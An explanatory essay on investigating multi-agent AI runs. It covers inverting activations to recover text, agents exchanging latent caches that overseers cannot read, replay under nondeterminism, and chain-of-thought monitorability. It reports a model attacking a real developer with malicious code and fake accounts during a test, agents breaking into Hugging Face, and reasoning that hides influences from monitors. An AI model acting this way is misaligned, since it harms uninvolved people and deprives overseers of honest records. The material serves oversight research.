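Sometimes the text is missing and the activations survive. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the calculation can, in principle, run in reverse. Let r(s; θ) be the final vector that a model with weights θ computes for a text s. Their theorem covers standard transformers that start from random weights and train for a finite number of steps. With probability one,

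$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

The proof treats the model as a smooth function of its weights. For any two different texts, the weights that would give both the same vector form a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Randomly chosen starting weights fall outside this set, and training doesn't move them into it. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with the same vector.

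The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, works from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token, computes the vector each would produce and keeps the one that matches. It then fixes that token and repeats the process for the next. It uses the model's gradients to choose which candidates to try first, so it rarely has to search much of the vocabulary. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered 10-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B, in about two minutes, and Llama 3.1 8B, in about nine minutes.

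A different search method did slightly worse, but an investigator could recognise its failed reconstructions without having the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used it to recover 97.5% of 10-token prompts from GPT-2 exactly at their most thorough setting, which took 27.5 seconds per token. Feeding a correctly recovered token back into the model reproduced the original vector almost perfectly. After a wrong token, the mismatch kept growing, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery.

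These prompts are all far shorter than an agent's context, and SIPIT needs the vectors for every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a text efficiently from the last vector alone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while models use numbers of limited precision. In Llama 3.3 70B, the last vector has 131,072 bits, so it can take fewer values than there are possible texts of more than about 7,700 tokens. Some long texts must therefore share a last vector, although nobody may ever find such a pair. This limit doesn't apply when there is a vector for every position.

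*Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes several ways to reconstruct a user's text from a KV cache, though the simplest works mainly on the first layer. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that storing a model's internal states amounts to storing the user's words. If a company deletes its agents' messages for privacy reasons but keeps their activations, an investigator or a thief might still be able to recover the messages.

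### Agents that exchange activations instead of text

The agents discussed so far communicate in words. Some researchers have tried to let one model pass its internal states directly to another, which Liu calls latent communication. Liu's survey covers 18 such methods published up to July 2026.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Interlat. The sender composes a plan, and the software collects the last-layer vector behind each token. A small trained adapter adjusts these vectors and inserts them into the receiver's input in place of word vectors. In a simulated household environment, a receiver with 7 billion parameters completed 70% of familiar tasks this way, compared with 64% when it got the same plan as text and 62% with no message. A separate model trained on written plans reached 67%. Du and colleagues also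 trained a sender to compress its message into as few as eight vectors, which it generates by feeding each vector back in as its next input, without writing any words. They call the work a feasibility study.

Cache-to-Cache, or C2C, connects different models. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, explain that both models read the same prompt and build their own KV caches. The caches are incompatible because the models differ in size and structure. A trained component called a fuser computes a correction from both caches and adds it to the receiving model's cache before that model starts to write.

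*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentMAS, which uses four copies of one model as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each of the first three reads its instructions and then takes a number of latent steps, feeding its last vector back in as the next input. It then passes on its whole KV cache, together with the caches it inherited. Only the solver writes text. The paper's own method passes the cache of a single layer, which cut the volume by a factor of 28 to 36 and often improved accuracy, so the receiver seems not to need most of what LatentMAS sends.

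An operator can record latent messages. For Llama 3.3 70B, the cache for 6,200 tokens would take about 2 gigabytes, compared with 13 kilobytes for the tokens. An operator can usually recompute the messages too. Latent steps involve no random choice of words, so the same input and weights produce the same cache, up to rounding. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) repeated runs of LatentMAS under identical conditions, including the seed for the solver's sampling, and the output matched bit for bit. With a few extra items, such as the number of latent steps and the weights of any adapter or fuser, an investigator can recover latent messages in the same sense as other activations.

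Whether anyone can read them depends on where they came from.

| Message | What the receiver gets | Is there matching text? |
|---|---|---|
| Interlat, full length | One vector per token of a plan | Yes, the plan |
| Interlat, compressed | As few as eight vectors | No |
| C2C | A correction to its own cache | Yes, the prompt both models read |
| LatentMAS | The caches of all earlier agents | For their instructions, but not for their latent steps |

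If the sender computed its cache from text, an investigator can read that text. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which also builds teams that pass caches, assumes that for two copies of the same model, receiving the cache is about the same as receiving the text behind it. The text shows what was available to the receiver, but not which part affected it. Latent steps have no such text, so the investigator can reproduce every number in the planner's message to the critic without having anything to read.

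An investigator can recover some information from the numbers in latent messages. *HyLaT* (2026), a system that mixes text with latent messages, includes a plot in which messages from different kinds of task form separate clusters. It also reports that agents attend strongly to one another's latent messages, but notes that attention patterns are not causal explanations. From these results, an investigator could learn little more than that a message was probably about mathematics.

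A network trained to read caches can do better when the investigator already has a question. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, built a small network that answers questions about a compressed KV cache by choosing from a fixed set of answers. They trained it on thousands of artificial messages whose facts they had chosen. On new messages of the same kind, it answered questions about the facts correctly more than 99% of the time. They also had each sender state publicly what it had sent, and replaced some of the caches with ones that differed in a single fact. Comparing the network's answers with the public statements caught 93% of the replacements and falsely flagged about 5% of genuine messages.

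Some information can therefore be read from latent messages. But the reader can answer only questions it was trained to answer, and the battery company might not think to ask about product versions until after the accident. Attackers can also evade the reader easily. The compression discards most of the cache, so the reader can't detect changes to the discarded part. When the researchers attacked their own system, changing the cache by 1% of its size was enough to make the receiver give the attacker's answer and pass the audit about 70% of the time.

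### Swapping one problem's message for another's

Someone who can't read a message can still test whether its content made any difference. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (August 2026), Cheng, Das and Ramnath did this by giving the receiver the cache that the sender had produced for a different problem. The replacement was as well formed as the original, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the mismatch. They also tried caches of zeros, and caches of random numbers with the same average and spread as the real ones.

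The experiments used two kinds of task. In the first, only the sender saw a list of four invented names, each paired with an invented word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. The second kind were standard benchmarks that the receiver could attempt alone: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and medical exam questions (MedQA). The table gives results with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, as the receiver. KVComm, another system, passes the caches of selected layers.

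| System and task | Right cache | Another problem's cache | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, private facts | 100% | 11% | 89 |
| KVComm, private facts | 32% | 23% | 9 |
| C2C, private facts | 23% | 23% | 0 |
| LatentMAS, GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.7% | 0.0 |
| LatentMAS, ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 97.0% | −0.4 |
| LatentMAS, MedQA | 75.2% | 74.8% | 0.4 |

In the test with private facts, LatentMAS clearly transmitted content. Receivers given a cache from another problem scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four names, because they used the cache and gave the answer that fitted that problem's list about 64% of the time. Receivers given a cache from a sender that had seen only an irrelevant list scored at about chance. C2C, as released, transmitted no detectable facts in this test, although its receivers did much worse with zeros than with any real cache.

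Whose cache the receiver got made almost no difference on the benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues set their margin at 2.8 points, the average gain LatentMAS's developers had reported over agents that use text. The effect of having the right cache was smaller than this margin in all seven combinations of benchmark and Qwen3 model. The largest advantage was 1.5 points, for the smallest model on GSM8K. They detected no advantage with a model from a different family either, but those results were too uncertain to rule one out.

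On MedQA, filling the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, but substituting a cache from an unrelated question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver therefore depended mostly on having a normal-looking cache. The zero-filling test alone could have been misread as strong evidence that the agents were sharing medical reasoning.

Zhang and Emu had published a similar but smaller audit of LatentMAS a month earlier, with less uniform results. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the latent message improved a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15 points. About 8 of those points remained when the message came from another problem, so about 7 depended on the right content. That estimate is rough because it comes from 60 problems with one run each. On GSM8K, they estimated that the right content added about 5 points for the same model, while Cheng and colleagues,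 with 500 problems and five runs, found 1.5. The larger study is more reliable on GSM8K, but it didn't include MATH-500. Content may well matter more on problems that the receiver finds hard.

An investigator can run the same test on ordinary messages by changing the words and rerunning the receiver. With latent communication, the investigator can't do the easier part of the job, which is reading the message to get an idea of what to test.

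Interlat, C2C and LatentMAS are research systems, and Rossi and colleagues describe text as the way LLM agents communicate today. Commercial servers reuse KV caches, but mainly to avoid processing the same text twice. Liu treats this reuse as separate from sending messages, and the text still exists. Latent communication requires access to the internals of both models, so firms that keep their agents opaque to each other can't use it between those agents. Most of the methods in the survey also assume that both agents run the same model.

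A company that runs all its agents on one open-weight model doesn't face this barrier, and it has a reason to try such a system, because Jin and colleagues report that their teams respond three to four times faster than teams that communicate in text. If the battery maker switched, it could still store or recompute everything its planner sent, but an investigator reading the log would no longer find a written instruction to the checker.

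## Random sampling and the limits of replay

An investigator can recompute the checker's activations because the log already contains the text the checker generated. Replay is harder because the checker has to generate its text again, and random sampling may produce different words.

Replays differ from the original run for two reasons. Operators usually let the software pick tokens at random, and the hardware can round its calculations differently each time. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stochastic CHAOS* that random sampling is a design decision that operators can switch off, but the rounding differences remain.

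### Temperature and seeds

A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the checker can write only "approved" or "revise", with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16, and at 2 they become 0.60 and 0.40. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "approved" approaches 1. "Temperature zero" therefore means always taking the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

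Greedy decoding makes a system more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. A checker that approves the outdated test report 70% of the time under random sampling will approve it every time under greedy decoding.

At higher temperatures the software needs random numbers, which it usually computes from a starting number called a seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so an investigator who knows the seed and the sampling algorithm can regenerate every draw. Many logs don't contain a seed, since the OpenTelemetry conventions require one only when the caller supplied it. Even with a logged seed, a replay may produce different output, because rounding can change the probabilities the software samples from. OpenAI lets customers set a seed but promises only "mostly consistent" results, according to Joshi and colleagues.

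### Why other users' requests matter

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a more extreme example. Its test program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the true answer of zero.

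Thinking Machines Lab argues that a common explanation for varying outputs is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, and the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. But the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. A model server also gives repeatable results if it receives exactly the same set of requests.

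To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size and contents vary with traffic. When the batch is large, each core can do the whole sum for one request. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and combine their subtotals. Splitting the sum adds the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. The amount of traffic can therefore occasionally change the checker's next word, even though other users' words don't enter the checker's context.

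The remedy is to make each calculation batch-invariant, which means adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is slower, because the software can no longer use the fastest method for each batch.

### How much outputs vary

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how hardware and batch size affect results under greedy decoding. They ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They also compared three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps far more than either. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, for a model that writes long reasoning and one that doesn't.

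| Model and measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, length | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, length | 211 tokens | 48 tokens | 0 |

The differences start at near-ties, where two words have similar probabilities. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another configuration it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead and the rest of the answer changed. Longer reasoning has more places where a near-tie can occur and more text after it that can change. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits but doing the calculations in FP32, which uses less memory than a full 32-bit model.

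A difference in number format alone can make a replay fail. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models and prompts on the same hardware in BF16 and FP16. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different text, depending on the model and task. Of the 100 mathematics prompts they examined closely for the small model TinyLlama, 59 diverged, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the step they measured. An auditor who runs a copy of the checker in a different format may therefore fail to reproduce the log even if nobody has tampered with it.

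Du and colleagues reduced these mismatches by recomputing the model's last step in FP32 when the two leading tokens were nearly tied. This raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU and added less than 4% to the running time. The benefit disappeared for batches of eight or more, and servers that handle many users often need batches at least that large.

Rounding also matters when the software samples at random. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same test questions in batches of 2 to 16, with the rest of each batch selected at random, and compared the token probabilities for four models on several types of hardware. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those close to 0 or 1 barely changed. The checker's 0.70 is in the range that varied.

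Batch-invariant software removes most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests in which SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, ran the same prompts 50 times in batches of varying size and content. Ordinary serving produced up to 18 different outputs for a single prompt, while the deterministic mode produced one output in every test. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes random sampling repeatable too.

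Deterministic mode was 34% slower on average, compared with the 61.5% slowdown Thinking Machines Lab had reported for its own version. In September 2025 LMSYS was aiming to reduce the slowdown to less than 20%. The mode did not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, or models split across more than two GPUs. The developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. A company could reasonably accept the slowdown for a battery-safety team but not for a customer-service chatbot.

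### From one token to a different report

Small risks add up over a long run. Suppose rounding shifts the probability of "approved" from 0.700 to 0.699, and the replay uses the original random number. The two runs choose differently only if that number falls between 0.699 and 0.700, which happens 0.1% of the time. If every token carried the same risk, the probability that a 10,000-token run repeats exactly would be

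$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

or about once in 22,000 attempts. For three agents that each write 10,000 tokens, it would be about once in 11 trillion. To have an even chance of repeating one agent's run, the risk per token would have to be below 0.007%. Real risks are much less evenly spread than this, because most tokens are nearly certain and a few are close calls.

The investigator can avoid the problem by inserting each logged token, as when recovering activations, but that can't reveal what else the agent might have written.

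A single near-tie between two words can change what the battery team tells its client. In the original run, the planner told the checker to "check that every claim has a citation". Suppose the planner's model gave "claim" only a slightly higher probability than "report" after "every". On replay, "report" ranks first, and the planner writes "check that every report covers the current cell". The checker opens the test report, finds the old version number and sends the draft back. The researcher searches again and finds that nobody has tested the current cell. The team then tells the client that it has no result, whereas in the original run it said that the cell had passed.

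Most changed tokens don't do this. If the planner had written "each" instead of "every", the checker would probably have done the same work. When Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a set of programming tasks, the BF16 and FP16 versions wrote identical text for only 26% of them, but their programs both passed or both failed on 98%. The versions' results differed more often on school mathematics, where one was right and the other wrong on 19% of problems.

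### Three questions to ask about a run

How much all this matters depends on what the investigator wants to know.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| What happened in this run? | A log of it |
| What usually happens in this situation? | Many re-runs |
| What would have happened in this run if one message had been different? | The log, the weights, the sampling algorithm and the random numbers |

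The log shows that the checker approved the draft, but not whether a checker in that position nearly always approves or whether this approval was a rare outcome. If the choice is a single token, the investigator can compute the probability of approval from the recovered activations. But if the checker first writes a page of reasoning, its chance of approving is an average over all the pages it might have written, and the practical way to estimate that is to run it many times. If 70 out of 100 re-runs end in approval, the underlying rate is probably between 60% and 78%.

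A single log can mislead readers about how often a model behaves a certain way. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access enabled. In one run, the model attacked a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but someone who read only the transcript of that attack might think the model always behaves this way. If the runs were independent attempts at the same task, the underlying rate of such actions was probably between 11% and 35%.

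Joshi and colleagues go further and argue against exact repeatability as the main goal. They prefer a stable distribution of outputs, and outputs whose meaning stays the same when the wording changes. They point out that a single deterministic answer hides rare but dangerous ones. This is a good argument against testing a system once at temperature zero, but a weaker one against deterministic serving, because an operator can run SGLang's deterministic mode with a thousand different seeds, observe the distribution, and still repeat any run exactly.

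### What this run would have done

An investigator cannot determine from the log, or from any number of ordinary re-runs, how this particular run would have gone if someone had sent a different message. Suppose a note from the researcher saying that the test report was two years old would have lowered the checker's probability of "approved" from 0.70 to 0.40. The investigator can compute both probabilities, but cannot determine from them whether the checker, which approved in the actual run, would still have approved after reading the note.

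The Gumbel-max model makes the question precise by separating the part of the choice that depends on the text from the part that is chance. For each token i, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1, converts it into noise, g, and adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total:

$$y = \arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

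With this formula for the noise, each token wins with exactly its own probability, so the method gives the same distribution as ordinary sampling. To find out what would have happened with the note, the investigator keeps the noise from the actual run, substitutes the new probabilities and checks which token wins.

The answer can go either way:

| | Noise for "approved", "revise" | Totals without the note | Totals with the note |
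|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1.2, 0.2 | 0.84, −1.00: approved | 0.28, −0.31: approved |
| Run B | 0.2, 0.1 | −0.16, −1.10: approved | −0.72, −0.41: revise |

Ordinary logs of Run A and Run B would be identical, and so would the probabilities. Yet the note would have made no difference in Run A and would have prevented the mistake in Run B. Under this model, 57% of the runs that ended in approval without the note (0.40 out of 0.70) would still have ended in approval with it.

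That figure depends on the sampling algorithm. The simple sampler described earlier, which compares a single number, u, with the probability of "approved", also gives 57%, but a sampler that first sorts the tokens from most to least probable gives 14%. Without the note, the sorting sampler also picks "approved" for any u below 0.70. With the note, "revise" comes first, so the sorting sampler picks it for any u below 0.60. If u was 0.2, the simple sampler would still have approved the draft with the note, but the sorting sampler would have sent it back. The sorting sampler approves in both cases only when u is between 0.60 and 0.70, which is 14% of its approvals without the note.

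These are the two extremes, because any sampler that matches the probabilities must approve in both cases between 10% (0.70 + 0.40 − 1) and 40% of the time. So an investigator who knows only the probabilities can conclude that there was a 14% to 57% chance that the checker would have approved anyway. Knowing the algorithm narrows this range to a single figure, and knowing the seed as well determines whether the checker would have approved.

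Some operators could already get that answer. SGLang's deterministic mode samples by adding Gumbel noise that it computes from the seed, so anyone with the seed, the weights and the full context can regenerate the noise for each token. Storing a seed takes a few bytes. If nobody stored it, the answer for that run is probably lost, though the token probabilities can still be recovered.

Even with the seed, the answer becomes less meaningful as the run continues. Suppose the software assigns noise by position, and the note makes the checker begin its reply with one extra word. The noise that originally decided between "approved" and "revise" now decides between other words, perhaps "the" and "a". The calculation still produces a definite outcome, but a different way of assigning the noise would produce another, so the outcome depends more on the sampling software than on how the checker used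 the evidence.

In a team, the investigator also has to rerun every agent that might have reacted to the change. If the checker asks the researcher a question that it didn't ask in the original run, the log contains no reply. The researcher has to generate one with its own random seed, and it may search a web that has changed since then.

### Replaying the AISI incident

For most purposes, re-running many times with a changed message is good enough. UK AISI did this after its July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a developer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The model had described the developer as a simulated character in the exercise, which suggested that it attacked because it lacked evidence that the developer was real.

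Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation. They went back to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code and edited the summary that had replaced its earlier context. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the developer's account was older than the exercise, that the model was connected to the live internet, or that an attack would affect real people. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI system, which had no internet access, simulated the responses of the model's tools. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

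The clarifications changed how the model answered when the researchers asked it directly. After about four, it replied more often than not that the attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person. But the rate of attacks stayed the same, and with all 16 clarifications the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

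This is strong evidence that more information about the developer would not have stopped the attack. The researchers mostly added clarifications in random bundles, so they can't say what each one did, but that matters little when the complete bundle had no visible effect. The drop from 25 to three is harder to interpret because the added section combined a prohibition on the attack, a reminder that the developer was real and outside the exercise, and an instruction to undo what the model had already done.

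Järviniemi and colleagues also gave the same summaries to other models, changing the weights but keeping the text. Ten models, including Mythos 5, continued the attack in 42% of all runs, but Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never did. It may be better aligned, or it may have been more suspicious, since it more often reasoned that someone might be testing it.

None of these were exact replays. Even in the version with no clarifications, the researchers had replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They also simulated the tools, and the model generated new responses. The study therefore shows how Mythos 5 tends to behave in situations like the one in July, but not what it would have done in that run if it had read one more sentence.

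How much chance seems to matter also depends on where the run starts. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only nine of 43 runs from the beginning, but it nearly always continued the attack when the researchers restarted it just before the malicious submission. The conditions weren't identical, but chance may have greatly affected whether the model reached that point and had very little effect on what it did next.

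Replays also become less reliable if a model notices that its surroundings aren't real. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in 9% of its replays. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it suspected a simulation too often. Even an operator that has stored an agent's whole context can't store the internet, so replaying an agent with web access requires a convincing substitute.

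### Whether a probability explains an outcome

Suppose the battery company has logged everything, including the random number 0.42 that led the checker to write "approved". Philosophers disagree about whether the probability of 0.70 explains the approval.

Richard Jeffrey argued that once we understand a chance process and the probabilities it gives, we understand its unlikely results as well as its likely ones, because the same process produced both. On his view, the company would have an explanation for the approval even if its probability had been 0.001. Carl Hempel's stricter account required the outcome to be highly probable.

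David Lewis thought that we can explain why a chance event happened by describing its causes, but that we can't explain why it happened rather than the alternative. The checker would have had the same instructions, draft and probabilities if it had written "revise", so none of them can explain the difference between the two outcomes.

The checker's randomness is unusual because it comes from a seed. An investigator can fully explain the difference by pointing out that 0.42 is below 0.70, but that explanation is of little use to the company. The seed has nothing to do with batteries, and another seed would have produced other mistakes. The company needs to know why the probability of approving an outdated report was as high as 0.70. If it had been 0.001, the company might reasonably attribute a single bad approval to bad luck, though an operator with a million similar runs should expect about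 a thousand bad approvals and would want to know why the probability wasn't lower.

An explanation of the team as a whole also has to include chance. The planner didn't assign anyone to match the report to the product, which made a wrong answer more likely. But with the same division of labour and a random number of 0.81, the checker would have sent the draft back.

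## Written reasoning as a partial record of computation

An investigator who wanted to know why the checker was so likely to approve an outdated report would probably start with its chain of thought. The word "approved" is compatible with several mistakes. The checker may have overlooked the version number in the test report. It may have seen the number but treated versions as outside its task, because the planner had asked only about citations. Or it may have assumed that the old cell and the new one were similar enough. The company would fix each mistake differently, and the chain of thought could show which one happened.

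AI developers use chains of thought in the same way. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring system would probably have caught them if it had been running. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor can usually recognise a highly destructive action without seeing the model's reasoning, but when a model does badly on a test of its abilities, its actions may look the same whether it failed or underperformed on purpose.

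Chains of thought are readable mostly because models learn from human writing. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) credits this early training for models' tendency to reason in ordinary language. The transformer's structure also helps. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so when a problem needs more steps in a row than those layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model's reasoning comes before its answer and can be part of how the model reaches it, unlike a committee member's account of a vote, which is given too late to affect the result.

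The chain of thought is therefore the most informative part of many transcripts. But the company may not be allowed to read it, the chain of thought may leave out what influenced the answer, and newer models can do more without writing one.

### What a customer receives

Suppose the checker runs on a Claude model that the battery company rents from Anthropic. *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, explains what the company gets back.

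| Part of the response | What the customer can read |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, at the default setting on recent models | Nothing |
| Reasoning, with summaries switched on | A summary by a different model |
| Full reasoning | Nothing, but the response includes an encrypted copy |
| Number of tokens generated | The full number, including hidden reasoning |

No setting returns the original text of the reasoning. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an empty field unless the customer asks for summaries. On several models, a customer who asks for the reasoning in the answer may receive a refusal.

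When the model continues after using a tool, the customer's software has to send back the encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which Anthropic's server decrypts to rebuild the model's context. The customer's disk may therefore contain everything the checker wrote to itself, but only Anthropic can read it, so an investigator would have to ask Anthropic for the text.

Customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens, so they can at least work out how many there were. If the checker's visible reply has 40 tokens and the bill covers 2,040 tokens, the checker produced about 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the approval.

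The hidden text also makes it harder to recompute activations. If the company moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the new model can't read the old model's reasoning, and the server drops it. An investigator who recovered the complete text and ran Opus 5.5 on it would compute activations for an input that included reasoning Opus 5.5 never received in the original conversation.

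Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary may remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure how often this happens, but it could matter here. Suppose the checker wrote "wait, this report covers the earlier cell", then found a reason to continue. A summary that mentioned only the citation would leave out the sentence the company most needs to see.

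Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason to withhold the original reasoning. Davies and Bearman add that competitors could train their own models on the text and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. They propose giving qualified outsiders access instead of publishing it, and some testers already have such access. UK AISI read GPT-6 Astra's raw reasoning while testing the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, could read it on two of its three days of testing. Apollo had no such access for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared how often the reasoning of Astra and the older GPT-5.5 referred to possible testing.

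Withholding is a commercial decision, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can log all of its reasoning.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Even the complete text might not explain the approval. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They call behaviour monitorable if someone who reads the text can detect or predict it. Under Li and colleagues' more exact definitions, a step in the reasoning is faithful if the model's activations encode its content and this encoding helps cause the output. A behaviour is monitorable by a particular kind of monitor if that monitor detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common answer.

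Monitorability therefore depends on the reader, while faithfulness doesn't. Suppose the checker always writes "citation present" before a bad approval, but the phrase plays no part in its decision. The company could catch the bad approvals by searching for those words, even though they don't explain the decision. Or suppose the checker faithfully writes out an argument about battery chemistry that neither the company nor its monitoring software can evaluate. The argument wouldn't help them catch the mistake.

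Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used hints to test whether models' chains of thought were faithful. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers then rewarded models in training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

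These figures are low partly because a model can copy the professor's answer from the hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about it. Li and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues that distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning the model uses to compute one. Hint tests mainly concern the first kind, so they may exaggerate how much a model leaves out when it solves a hard problem. But many of an agent's decisions are easy, and the checker could decide that a citation is good enough without writing down any reasoning.

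Li and colleagues also found a case where the reasoning seemed to matter but a monitor still couldn't judge it. They asked DeepSeek-14B to look for security vulnerabilities in 200 pieces of code. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability, and removed the variation along it while the model worked. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the model's written reasoning was connected to its verdict.

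Three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their majority rating matched the human rating 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case, all three judges accepted DeepSeek-14B's incorrect argument that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The judges included GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1, so today's best models might do better.

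In another experiment, on a small set of cases, the monitor correctly distinguished answers that a hint had changed from those it hadn't. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning added nothing measurable, and the monitor's success was little evidence of faithfulness. Seven different analyses of the model's activations also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The battery company could therefore have a monitor that catches every bad approval and still not know whether the checker's reasoning explains any of them.

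### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI gives one model a task and asks a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first one did. For example, the monitor may have to decide whether a hint influenced an answer, or whether a program passes its tests by cheating. OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

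TPR is the share of cheating that the monitor detects, and TNR is the share of honest work that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that had only the actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was harder to monitor from its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning and more often wrote little or none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

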